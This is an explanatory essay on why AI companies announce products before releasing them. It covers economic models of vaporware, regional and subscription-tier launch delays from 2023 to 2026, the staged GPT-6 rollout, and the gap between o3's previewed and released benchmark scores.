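Antitrust cases led economists to study early product announcements. Levy's *Vaporware* (1996) recounts that a central accusation in *United States v. IBM* was that IBM had gained market power by announcing computers while they were still early in development. "Vaporware" is the software industry's word for promised products that arrive very late or never. Fisher, McGowan and Greenwood defended the practice in a 1983 book on the case. They argued that true information helps buyers and that a firm that lied would soon lose its customers' trust.

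Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, showed how even a true announcement can do harm. They assumed that a product, like a telephone, becomes more valuable as more people use compatible ones, and that the new product is incompatible with the old. If nobody knows the new product is coming, people keep buying the old one, and each purchase makes it more attractive to the next buyer, so the new product may arrive too late to catch up. An announcement persuades some buyers to wait, which leaves the old product with fewer users when the new one arrives, and the market may adopt the new one instead. Those who waited are better off, but people who already own the old product lose the benefit of a growing network, as do later buyers who would have preferred it. Farrell and Saloner concluded that the overall effect on welfare was ambiguous.

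In that model, every announcement is true and buyers believe it. Levy, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, dropped that assumption. Two firms in his model sell equivalent products, and one of them will release an upgrade at an early, middle or late date that only it knows. Buyers who expect the upgrade soon will join that firm's network now and pay more for its existing product. A firm that can only manage the late date will promise the early one if buyers think the early date is more likely than not. If they think it is less likely, the false promise isn't profitable. A false date therefore most benefits a firm that buyers trust, but lying reduces that trust.

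A third use of an early announcement is to discourage other companies from developing a competing product. Bayus, Jain and Rao modelled this in 2001, assuming that false announcements harm the company that makes them. They also collected data on 123 software products that companies had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995. About 47% came out more than three months late, and over a fifth more than nine months late. They thought some of the delays were accidental, but found evidence that some firms had deliberately promised unrealistic dates. Long delays were therefore common in software decades before AI products such as Sora.

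*Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) examines whether buyers should believe such promises. It treats an announcement as "cheap talk", a claim that costs nothing to make. In the 2005 working-paper version, a firm develops two products in succession, each of high or low quality. Firms differ in how likely they are to produce high quality. The firm knows a product's quality before release, but buyers do not. Buyers cannot get compensation if the product disappoints them, and they cannot buy the existing product now and switch later.

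If the firm had only one product to sell, it would always claim high quality and buyers would ignore it. If it also plans a second product, fewer buyers will wait for that one after catching the firm exaggerating the first. That loss matters more to innovative firms, which expect to have something good to sell. When the second product is important enough, firms above a certain level of ability tell the truth about a weak first product, while the rest lie. The announcement is then somewhat informative, though less than it appears. Choi and colleagues showed that buyers who understand this are better off on average than they would be under a government ban on early announcements. They warned that the result may not hold in markets with network effects, where Farrell and Saloner had found harm from such announcements.

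There is more theory than evidence on whether announcements make buyers wait. Dranove and Gandal (2003), in *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, studied sales of DVD players to dealers from April 1997 to June 2000. In September 1997 the retailer Circuit City announced DIVX, a rival format whose discs would not play on ordinary DVD players, without a firm release date. Circuit City had nothing to demonstrate for months, and DIVX reached the wider market about a year after the announcement. Sales of DVD players dipped in autumn 1997, and the data were generally consistent with the announcement having briefly slowed DVD's growth. DVD recovered, and Circuit City abandoned DIVX in June 1999 after investing more than $207 million. Dranove and Gandal could not tell whether Circuit City had announced DIVX early to hurt DVD or had sincerely expected to be ready.

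Announcing early can also backfire. In 1983 the Osborne Computer Corporation described its next computers before it could sell them, customers stopped buying its current one, and the company went bankrupt. Hendricks and Singhal studied 101 firms that had missed deadlines for new products and found that announcing the delay lowered their market value by 5.25% on average.

### A buyer who waits

A numerical example illustrates the choice that Choi and colleagues describe. Suppose a video editor can buy one company's tool today, and it is worth $100 to her, after subtracting the price, in each half of the coming year. A better-known rival has announced its own tool for the second half, which would be worth the same $100 plus an extra amount, s.

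value of buying the rival's tool now = $100 + $100 = $200

value of waiting = $0 + ($100 + s)

She should wait if she expects s to be more than $100, the benefit she gives up in the first half of the year. Suppose s is $180 if the new tool is as good as the company claims and $40 if it is mediocre. Of the companies that might make such an announcement, 30% have the good tool, and all of these say so. Her decision then depends on how many of the other 70% make the same claim.

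| Share of companies with a mediocre tool that claim to have a good one | Chance that an announced tool is good | Expected s | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $180 | Wait |
| 50% | 46% | $105 | Wait |
| 75% | 36% | $91 | Buy the rival's tool |
| All | 30% | $82 | Buy the rival's tool |

The announcement persuades the buyer to wait as long as no more than about 57% of the companies with mediocre tools exaggerate. If half of them do and she waits, she ends the year $80 better off if the tool is good and $60 worse off if it is mediocre. If the tool slips to the following year, she ends the year with nothing. The rival loses the sale in all three cases.

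All this depends on her being unable to switch. If the rival sells its tool by the month, she can use it for the first half of the year and cancel when the new one arrives. That is worth $380 if the new tool is good and $240 if it is mediocre. Both are $100 more than she would get by waiting, so she has no reason to wait even if she believes the announcement.

The theory that buyers wait for an announced product fits most AI products of this period poorly, because they were monthly subscriptions. A film student who wanted Sora in July 2024 could pay for Runway for five months, then switch when Sora was released in December. The theory fits better for customers who would find it hard to switch, such as a studio deciding how to organise its production or a company building software around one developer's API.

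The theory suits a phone better, since most people keep one for years. Yet Apple's announcement gave people a reason to buy at once, because the iPhone 16 was on sale and the personalised Siri was supposed to arrive later as a free update. This is close to Levy's model, in which customers buy a firm's current product because they expect the upgrade. In that model, a trusted firm can gain most by promising too early a date, and Apple had an unusually good record of shipping what it showed. The buyers make much the same argument in their lawsuit.

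### Strategy, safety, computing power or engineering

A company may have different reasons for when it announces a product and when it releases it. The announcement dates look competitive. OpenAI presented Sora on the day Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, and GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. Google compared Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 when many people thought Google had fallen behind. Competition over announcements doesn't explain why the products then took so long to release. Delaying Sora until December had no obvious benefit for OpenAI, since it gave Luma, Runway and Kuaishou half a year to win customers.

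If OpenAI hoped to discourage rivals from entering the market, it failed. But it had little to lose by announcing early, because it had no older video product that customers might stop buying, as Osborne's customers had stopped buying its old computer. Investors and business partners were also part of the audience. Alphabet's shares rose about 5% the day after the Gemini announcement, and Apple's rose about 7% the day after it presented Apple Intelligence. Share prices respond to everything a company says that day, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the unreleased features.

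For Sora, a shortage of computing power explains more of the delay than the other reasons OpenAI gave. The company replaced the model with a faster one, cut the maximum clip length by two thirds, rationed use and still had to close sign-ups within hours. It also introduced the $200 Pro plan four days before the launch. The technology commentator Ed Zitron concluded that week that OpenAI could not afford to offer Sora to the public. The service continued for 16 months, so he was wrong in the short run, but the later losses support his view of the cost.

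A shortage of computing power cannot fully explain the delay, because OpenAI could have raised the price and sold Sora to a few thousand studios in the summer of 2024. It did not, which suggests that the model was not yet good enough or safe enough to sell. There is some evidence for each explanation. Reviewers were still finding basic errors in December, and OpenAI still barred nearly everyone from uploading pictures of people, which fits its concern about impersonation. The launch came 34 days after the American presidential election, which fits the concern about elections, though a company waiting only for the vote would have been ready to launch in November.

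Safety is a more plausible explanation for the delay of GPT-4o's voice feature. OpenAI named specific problems, published its test results and released a feature that did less than the one it had demonstrated. But it also cited infrastructure in the same statement, and a gradual rollout helps with both. OpenAI offered no comparable explanation in 2024 for the delay of image generation. The overload in March 2025 makes a shortage of processors plausible, and Google's release two weeks earlier may have influenced the release date.

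Ordinary testing could account for the 64 days between Ultra's announcement and its release, since OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4. But no delay in safety work or engineering required Google to present typed prompts as a conversation in its edited video. The video is the clearest case of persuasion among these products, and it concerned the model's abilities rather than its release date.

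Apple's own account suggests that engineering problems caused the Siri delay. Apple rebuilt the product and then turned to a competitor's models, which it would not have done if it had lacked only a safety review. How much Apple knew in June 2024 remains in dispute. If its engineers had a version that usually worked, Apple made the kind of mistake that was common among software companies in the 1980s and 1990s. If they had little more than a video of the intended result, Apple resembles the less capable firm in Choi and colleagues' model, which promises high quality regardless of the quality of its product.

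Internal test results from the day of the announcement would settle that question if they showed how often the product succeeded at the demonstrated task on requests that nobody had selected. The lawsuits could bring some of those results to light. For the other cases, it would help to compare the model shown with the model released. A company delayed by safety work would probably release much the same model with more refusals and filters, while one delayed by computing costs would probably release a smaller or faster model or impose strict quotas.

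Testing for an effect on rivals would require monthly subscription figures for Runway and similar services from before and after February 2024, like the data Dranove and Gandal had for DVD players. A drop in new annual contracts but not in monthly ones would be especially useful evidence, because only annual customers had a reason to wait.

The companies' own forecasts can also be checked for bias. Honest estimates should sometimes be too pessimistic, so a developer that announces many products should release some of them early. OpenAI missed its first target for voice, and Apple missed its first for Siri. Google met its target of "early next year" for Ultra, but that target was vague enough to be easy to meet. If a developer's misses were all late across many launches, that would suggest bias. The pattern would not show whether the developer was deliberately exaggerating or just optimistic,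 but a forecaster could correct for either by adding the developer's usual delay to its next promised date.

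## Region limits and subscription tiers, 2023 to 2026

A user's country and subscription can each affect what they get at launch. Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the United States in October 2024 and in the European Union five months later. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to "everyone" in October 2026, people on the free version of ChatGPT got a cheaper model than subscribers did.

### How much longer Europe waited

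A region's extra delay is the time its residents wait after a product has become generally available somewhere else:

extra delay = date of general availability in the region − first date of general availability anywhere

| Product | First available elsewhere | Available in the EU | Extra days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 10 May 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 64 |
| Claude, app | 11 July 2023 | 14 May 2024 | 308 |
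| ChatGPT custom instructions, Plus | 20 July 2023 | 21 August 2023 | 32 |
| GPT-4o voice, Plus and Team | 24 September 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2 models that read images | 25 September 2024 | No date given | Open |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 154 |
| Sora | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 81 |
| ChatGPT deep research, Pro | 2 February 2025 | 5 February 2025 | 3 |

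OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give the dates for custom instructions, a setting that steers ChatGPT's answers. The median of the seven completed delays is 64 days, but most of these cases made the news, so an ordinary launch probably involved a shorter wait or none.

Canadians got access to Google's chatbot in February 2024, seven months after the EU, and to Claude in June 2024, a few weeks after Europeans did. Canada has neither the EU's data protection law nor its AI Act, so European law cannot be the only reason companies leave countries out.

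### Data protection

Bard's delay in the EU had the clearest legal cause. In June 2023 Google told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises it because its European headquarters are in Dublin, that it planned to launch Bard that week. The commission replied that it had not seen a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires before a company handles personal data in a way that carries high risks. Google postponed the launch, gave users more information and more control over their data, and agreed to report to the commission three months after launch. It also used the time to expand Bard from the three languages available in May, which were foreign to most Europeans, to more than 40.

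Google had recently seen a risk of launching first when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks.

Anthropic gave no reason for Claude's longer absence when it announced the European launch. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR almost unchanged after leaving the EU, yet the Claude app launched there 308 days before it launched in the EU. The wording of the law therefore cannot explain the difference, although the risk of enforcement might. Anthropic was also a small company with limited computing power. It had opened its API to European developers earlier in 2024, but a consumer app brings in more personal data and more support work than an API.

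OpenAI rarely named a law when it withheld a feature from a region, but the countries and customers it left out can suggest the reason. In June 2025 it let ChatGPT search a user's files in services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Team and Enterprise customers got the feature worldwide, while Plus and Pro subscribers got it everywhere except the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK. The EU's competition law and AI Act do not apply in Switzerland or the UK, but both countries have data protection laws similar to the GDPR. Under such laws, a company that connects its own files normally carries the main legal responsibility for them, whereas OpenAI carries it for a consumer's account. Data protection law therefore fits the exclusions better than the AI Act or a shortage of chips.

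OpenAI sometimes changed a feature for Europe as well as delaying it. When it extended ChatGPT's memory of past conversations to free users in June 2025, Europeans had to choose to enable the upgrade, while users elsewhere who already had memory on received it automatically.

### Competition law and the AI Act

In June 2024 Apple said it would keep Apple Intelligence out of the EU that year because of the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products. Apple argued that opening its system to them could compromise users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called the announcement a "stunning" admission that Apple was using AI to shut out competitors where it was already dominant.

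The European Commission had applied the Digital Markets Act to the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad but not the Mac, and Europeans who set their Macs to US English could use Apple Intelligence from October 2024. Data protection law and the AI Act covered Macs too, so neither can have been the obstacle. This supports Apple's claim that the Digital Markets Act was the reason for the delay on iPhones, but it does not settle whether the Act made a launch unsafe or merely unattractive. Apple launched the features on iPhones in Europe in March 2025 under the same law, with support for French, German, Italian and Spanish. It cited the Act again that September, when it withheld live translation through AirPods from Europeans for about three months.

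In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment there was "unpredictable". The Llama 3.2 licence then barred people and companies based in the EU from using the image-reading models directly, though they could use other companies' products built on them. Europeans could still use the text-only models in the same release. Meta's dispute was over training data. In June the Irish regulator had asked it to pause plans to train on Europeans' public posts, and it did. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems replied that Meta could train on the posts of people who consented and was choosing not to ask them.

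Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, where the law was nearly the same, because it was less uncertain about how British regulators would apply that law. Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, had the same exclusion in its licence as Llama 3.2. In May 2025, Meta began training on Europeans' posts after a German court declined to stop it.

Commentators often blamed the AI Act for delays that began before its main rules applied. The Act took effect in stages: bans on certain practices in February 2025, duties for makers of general-purpose models in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce those duties in August 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4o's voice mode in Europe more than three months before the ban on inferring emotions at work or school applied, and did not withdraw it afterwards, although some users had blamed that ban for the delay. OpenAI's shortage of capacity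 at launch is a simpler explanation than the law for Sora's delay, since adding Europe would have lengthened the queue.

The AI Act matters more to releases in late 2026, although it may affect their form as much as their date. On 12 October, Meta released Muse Wonder to developers through its API and coding tool, and it planned to use the model in the paid version of its Muse agent. Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights, and that the Act exempts genuinely open models from some paperwork. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. If Muse Wonder is in that category, publishing the weights would spare Meta little of that paperwork.

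By autumn 2026, Europeans generally got OpenAI's new chat models at the same time as everyone else, and waited mainly for features that handle more personal data. OpenAI's October rollout of GPT-6 in ChatGPT was global. But when OpenAI launched "dots", agents that connect to a user's apps and keep working between conversations, on 29 September 2026, it excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It did not exclude Business Premium customers there, just as it had exempted business customers in 2025.

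### Features that start on expensive plans

Developers ration costly features by limiting them to higher-priced subscription tiers. Because anyone can buy a $200 plan, a feature can be publicly available long before most users have access to it.

| Feature in ChatGPT | First plan and date | Cheaper plan and date | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-level model | Plus, 14 March 2023 | Free, 13 May 2024 (GPT-4o) | 426 |
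| First voice feature | Plus, 25 September 2023 | Free, 21 November 2023 | 57 |
| DALL-E 3 | Plus, 16 October 2023 | Free, 8 August 2024 | 297 |
| Deep research | Pro, 2 February 2025 | Plus, 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| Deep research | Pro, 2 February 2025 | Free, 24 April 2025 | 81 |

Microsoft offered GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 free through Bing before OpenAI offered them to free ChatGPT users. Someone who followed only ChatGPT's free version would therefore have thought these capabilities became available later than they did.

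OpenAI rationed deep research, which searches the web for several minutes and writes a report with citations, by subscription tier. At first, Pro subscribers got 100 reports a month for $200, and Plus subscribers got 10 for $20. Dividing the subscription price by the limit gives $2 a report for both tiers. In April OpenAI raised the monthly limits to 250 and 25, which lowered that figure to 80 cents. Free users got five reports from a lighter version that ran on a smaller model. Competition probably sped up these changes, since Perplexity had offered a free feature of the same name since 14 February and Google since 13 March.

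Google kept Deep Think limited to its top-tier plan for longer. This mode lets a Gemini model explore several lines of reasoning at once before it answers. Google announced it on 20 May 2025 and released it 73 days later, on 1 August, to subscribers of its $250-a-month Ultra plan. The mode was still limited to Ultra in the Gemini app when Google upgraded it in February 2026, 195 days after the release. Gemini 4 Carbon also reached top-tier subscribers first, in October 2026.

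A capability can also get cheaper because a new model replaces the expensive one. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol 26 days after its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and describes it on its *Research* page as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the API price. A forecaster who tracked only Astra's price would have missed the date when most of its ability became cheap.

### GPT-6, from 3 September to 8 October 2026

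OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September but wrote in its release notes that "Astra is not yet generally available." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that access began with a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, and that subscribers and API developers would follow "in the coming days".

Subscribers were angry, and Sam Altman called the rollout "messy" the next day. OpenAI offered paying users one reset of their usage limits for each day they went without the model. *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Altman had announced access for all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users by the end of 4 September in the United States. For Plus subscribers, the delay from launch to general availability was about one day.

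That access covered only part of ChatGPT. By 2026 the app had separate areas for ordinary conversation (Chat), longer tasks (Work) and programming (Codex). Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* reported that the best model for Plus subscribers in Chat was still GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI offered Astra in Chat only on Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, under the name "GPT-6 Pro". Pro subscribers could send it 50 messages a week on the $100-a-month plan, or 200 a week on the $200 plan.

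| Date in 2026 | Free and Go, in Chat | Plus, in Chat | Pro, in Chat | Plus and Pro, in Work and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 models |
| 4 to 7 September | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra | Astra added |
| 22 September | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra | GPT-6 Sol and Luna added |
| 29 September | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol added, Pro first |
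| 7 October | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol and Astra | No change |
| 8 October | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol and Astra | No change |

OpenAI titled its post of 7 October "GPT-6 and Intelligent UI for everyone", but that day's rollout covered only Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise. Free users and subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan, began getting GPT-6 on 8 October, 35 days after the launch. *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported the expansion that day.

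OpenAI staged the release for two reasons, according to Notebookcheck. Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework, and a spokesperson described it as a very large model that strained computing capacity. The cybersecurity rating could explain why selected organisations got access first. Capacity better explains why Astra was kept out of Chat on the Plus plan, since the same subscribers could already use it in Codex, where it is probably more useful to a hacker.

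Because Astra and Luna were both called GPT-6, users could confuse them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, but a free user who asked "GPT-6" a question on 9 October was using Luna. That user might see Luna fail a hard question and conclude that OpenAI's claims were false, or might never test it and assume that the free app could do what Astra had done.

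OpenAI made free users wait for some releases but not others. It offered GPT-5 to free users from its launch in August 2025, according to Geo News' *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT-5 free for all users*. In May 2026 it updated the default model for everyone at once, as Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported, and reserved only some personalisation for Plus and Pro at first. After GPT-5.6's release on 9 July, free users waited at least four weeks for Luna, and Sol stayed on the Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

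### Which models people use

People often don't use the better models available to them. In August 2025, the most important difference was between ordinary chat models and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On 10 August, three days after GPT-5's launch, Altman released figures on how many free and paying users used reasoning models (quoted in Willison, 2025).

| ChatGPT users | Used a reasoning model each day, before GPT-5 | After GPT-5 |
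|---|---|---|
| Free | Less than 1% | 7% |
| Plus | 7% | 24% |

Before GPT-5, Plus subscribers could choose o3, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model on that plan, from a menu, but on a given day 93% of them used no reasoning model. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) uses the figures to argue that GPT-5's reception fell so far short of OpenAI's expectations partly because the company had misjudged how people used its product.

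GPT-5 came with a router, software that automatically sent harder questions to a reasoning model, so many users did not have to select one themselves. The "after" figures also cover only the first few days, when curiosity was high. The increase therefore does not mean that people had changed their minds about reasoning models.

Around that time about 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid, according to The Information. If the same held for daily users, the share of all users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from at most 1.3% to about 8%:

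share after GPT-5 = (95% × 7%) + (5% × 24%) ≈ 8%

The daily shares in Altman's post don't show how many people had ever tried one of these models, because they don't show whether the same people used them each day. If exactly 1% of free users did so each day and they were always the same people, 1% would have tried one by the end of a 30-day month. If each day's users were a fresh random draw, the figure would be 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%.

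OpenAI later removed the router from the cheaper plans. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that from 11 December 2025, free and Go users got GPT-5.2 Instant by default, and the app no longer passed their harder questions to a stronger model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* suggested that most users did not want to wait minutes for an answer. In August 2026 free users got a "Think" button for harder questions, and in September OpenAI ended automatic switching for Plus and Pro too. The 7% and 24% figures are therefore for a system that no longer exists, and use of reasoning models may well have fallen when people had to select them manually again.

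### Do free users underrate AI?

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued in April 2026 that many people let one session with free ChatGPT define their opinion of AI, according to Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026). Axios divided the public into power users, who run agents around the clock, doubters, who see glitchy chatbots, and resisters, who understand the technology and reject it. This is a journalist's classification and does not measure how many people belong to each group or which plan they use.

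Altman's figures support one part of Karpathy's argument. On a typical day in the summer of 2025, more than nine in ten free users did not use a reasoning model, so they could not learn from their own chats what the best public models could do. But the figures don't measure opinions. People also learn about AI from the news, from colleagues and from accounts their employers pay for, and a free user who has read about Astra may have a higher opinion of AI than a subscriber who uses ChatGPT to tidy up emails.

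Opinion surveys do little to fill this gap, because pollsters usually ask people how often they use AI, but not which model or plan they use. A Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025 found that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts surely have better access, but their views may also differ because they chose to work on AI and many earn their living from it. The question was also about AI's effects rather than its capabilities, and someone can think a technology is both very capable and harmful.

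Comparing paying and free users would have a similar flaw, since people who already think highly of AI are more likely to buy a subscription. A fairer test would take a group of free users and give a random half of them a paid plan for a month. Researchers would then ask everyone which of 20 tasks the best public model could complete, and compare the answers with the model's results. If the free group guessed too low and the group with the paid plan came closer, access would be the cause. If both guessed equally low, better access would not be enough to correct the error.

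A subscription would probably correct only part of it. Karpathy also argued that recent progress was most visible in programming and other technical work, which many subscribers never try. The feature a person uses can also matter as much as the plan. Willison (2026) noted in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, with knowledge that ended in April 2024, although people might expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest. OpenAI did not let voice conversations draw on GPT-5.6 or Astra until 9 September.

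## The o3 preview and its effect on forecasts, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, on 20 December 2024 and presented its results on several difficult tests. On 16 April 2025, 117 days later, it released a different model under the same name, which scored much lower on two of those tests. A survey asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025 was open at the time of the announcement, which allows a comparison of forecasts made before and after it.

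OpenAI announced o3 at the end of a 12-day series of launches. Before the broadcast, Willison (2024) guessed in *Live blog* that there would be no new model to try, because OpenAI had titled the broadcast "Early evals for OpenAI o3". OpenAI reported that o3 scored 96.7% on a mathematics competition and 87.7% on PhD-level science questions, compared with 83.3% and 78.0% for its existing model, o1. Only researchers who wanted to help test the model's safety could apply to use it. Sam Altman said OpenAI planned to launch a smaller version, o3-mini, around the end of January and o3 "shortly after that".

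OpenAI then changed its plans for o3 twice. Waters (2025) reported in *OpenAI to Unify AI Models with GPT-5 Launch* that, a few weeks into 2025, chief product officer Kevin Weil still expected to release o3 in February or March. On 12 February, Altman cancelled the separate release and said GPT-5 would include o3's technology (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 4 April, 51 days later, he announced a "change of plans" and said o3 would come out after all, "probably in a couple of weeks" (Willison, 2025). He explained that combining OpenAI's models had been harder than expected and that the company wanted enough capacity for GPT-5, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5 is on hold as OpenAI changes plans* (2025).

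When o3 came out on 16 April, developers and Plus, Pro and Team subscribers could use it immediately, according to OpenAI (2025). Enterprise and Edu customers got access a week later. Free users could try only o4-mini, a smaller model released the same day. Pro subscribers got o3-pro, a version that runs for longer before answering, on 10 June, 172 days after the December announcement.

The 117-day gap applies only to the name "o3", because OpenAI never released the version it had tested in December. Altman presented the change as an improvement. Voice of Nigeria's *OpenAI to Launch o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Amid Strategy Shift* (2025) quotes him as saying OpenAI had been able to "really improve on what we previewed for o3 in many ways". The released model could do things the preview could not, such as reason about images.

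### The ARC-AGI scores

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a hidden rule changes them. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The best scores had risen only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test. OpenAI's o1 had reached 32% at its highest setting.

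ARC Prize tested the o3 preview on 100 unpublished puzzles. It tested the released model on the same set in April.

| Version of o3 | Setting | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% | $26 |
| Preview | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Released | Low reasoning effort | 41% | $1.22 (on ARC-AGI-2) |
| Released | Medium reasoning effort | 53% | $2.52 (on ARC-AGI-2) |
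| Released | High reasoning effort | No valid score | Not given |

A sample is one attempt by the model at a puzzle. In the cheaper setting, the preview used 33.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, for 600 samples. In the expensive setting, it used 5.7 billion tokens for 102,400 samples. Both work out at about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra computing power was used for more attempts of about the same length.

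The preview's costs are estimates, because OpenAI never sold it. ARC Prize has repriced the runs twice as OpenAI published prices for similar models, and now uses o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. At that price, the 100 puzzles cost $456,000 in the expensive setting, or $4,560 each, compared with the $5 or so per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives costs for the released model only on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the test used for the preview. These costs suggest that the released model cost roughly a tenth as much per puzzle as the preview did in its cheaper setting, but the two figures come from different tests and may reflect different prices per token.

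ARC Prize lists five differences between the preview and released versions of o3. OpenAI confirmed that the released version was a different model. It could process images, while the preview handled only text. It used less computing power per question. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles but did not train the released model directly on the test, though its other training data probably included some of the puzzles. OpenAI also tuned the released model for chat and other products.

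In December, ARC Prize called the preview "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating. It also warned that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles and might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2. The released model scored under 3% on that test. After the April results, The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* advised caution about results from unpublished models.

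The released model was still a large advance on earlier public models. It scored 53%, compared with 32% for o1, and ARC Prize found it the strongest publicly available model it had tested. Anyone who had dismissed the December result as a stunt would have been surprised by the April release. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark's third version, in an ARC Prize test under favourable conditions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026).

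### The FrontierMath scores

FrontierMath consists of several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which would take an expert hours or days to solve. Each has an answer that a computer can check, such as a number or a matrix. The research group Epoch AI built the benchmark and published it in November 2024, when the best models solved about 2% of the problems.

OpenAI announced a month later that o3 had solved more than 25%. Mark Chen, who led OpenAI's research, said it had used "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, meaning that the model did far more computation on each problem than usual. On 18 April 2025, two days after the release, Epoch AI published its own result for o3, about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* pointed out that both the model and the set of problems may have changed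 in the meantime.

OpenAI was also more involved in FrontierMath than most people realised in December. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI could see the solutions to all of them except a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still putting together. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known this. Epoch AI had needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which OpenAI gave shortly before the o3 announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that the two organisations had verbally agreed that OpenAI would not train on the material.

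FrontierMath, including a harder tier that Epoch AI added after the o3 announcement, has since become easy for the best models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Why the scores fell

On ARC-AGI-1, the released o3 model at its medium setting scored 34.5 points lower than the preview at its high-compute setting. About a third of that drop comes from using less compute, since the preview's own score fell 11.8 points when ARC Prize cut the number of samples from 1,024 to 6 and changed nothing else.

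The remaining 22.7 points are harder to divide among causes. The released model gave no answer to 7 of the 100 puzzles at medium effort, and ARC Prize counted those as wrong. Solving all 7 would have raised its score to 60%, so missing answers account for at most 7 points. The computing budget probably explains some of the rest. Moving from low to medium effort roughly doubled the released model's cost and raised its score by 12 points, while the preview had needed 172 times as much computing for a similar gain. This suggests the released model was still limited by its budget at medium effort.

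A complete run at high effort would have helped settle this, but when ARC Prize attempted one, the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got about 30 right. Its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize excluded the run because the puzzles the model finished tended to be the easier ones.

The effect of training on the public puzzles is unknown. ARC Prize scored the preview on different puzzles, so it could not have memorised the answers from the public ones. But practice on 75% of the training set could have taught it the format and the recurring kinds of rules. ARC Prize said in December that it had not tested a version without this training. Only OpenAI could run that test, and without it nobody can separate the effect of practice from the effects of the new model or its tuning for chat.

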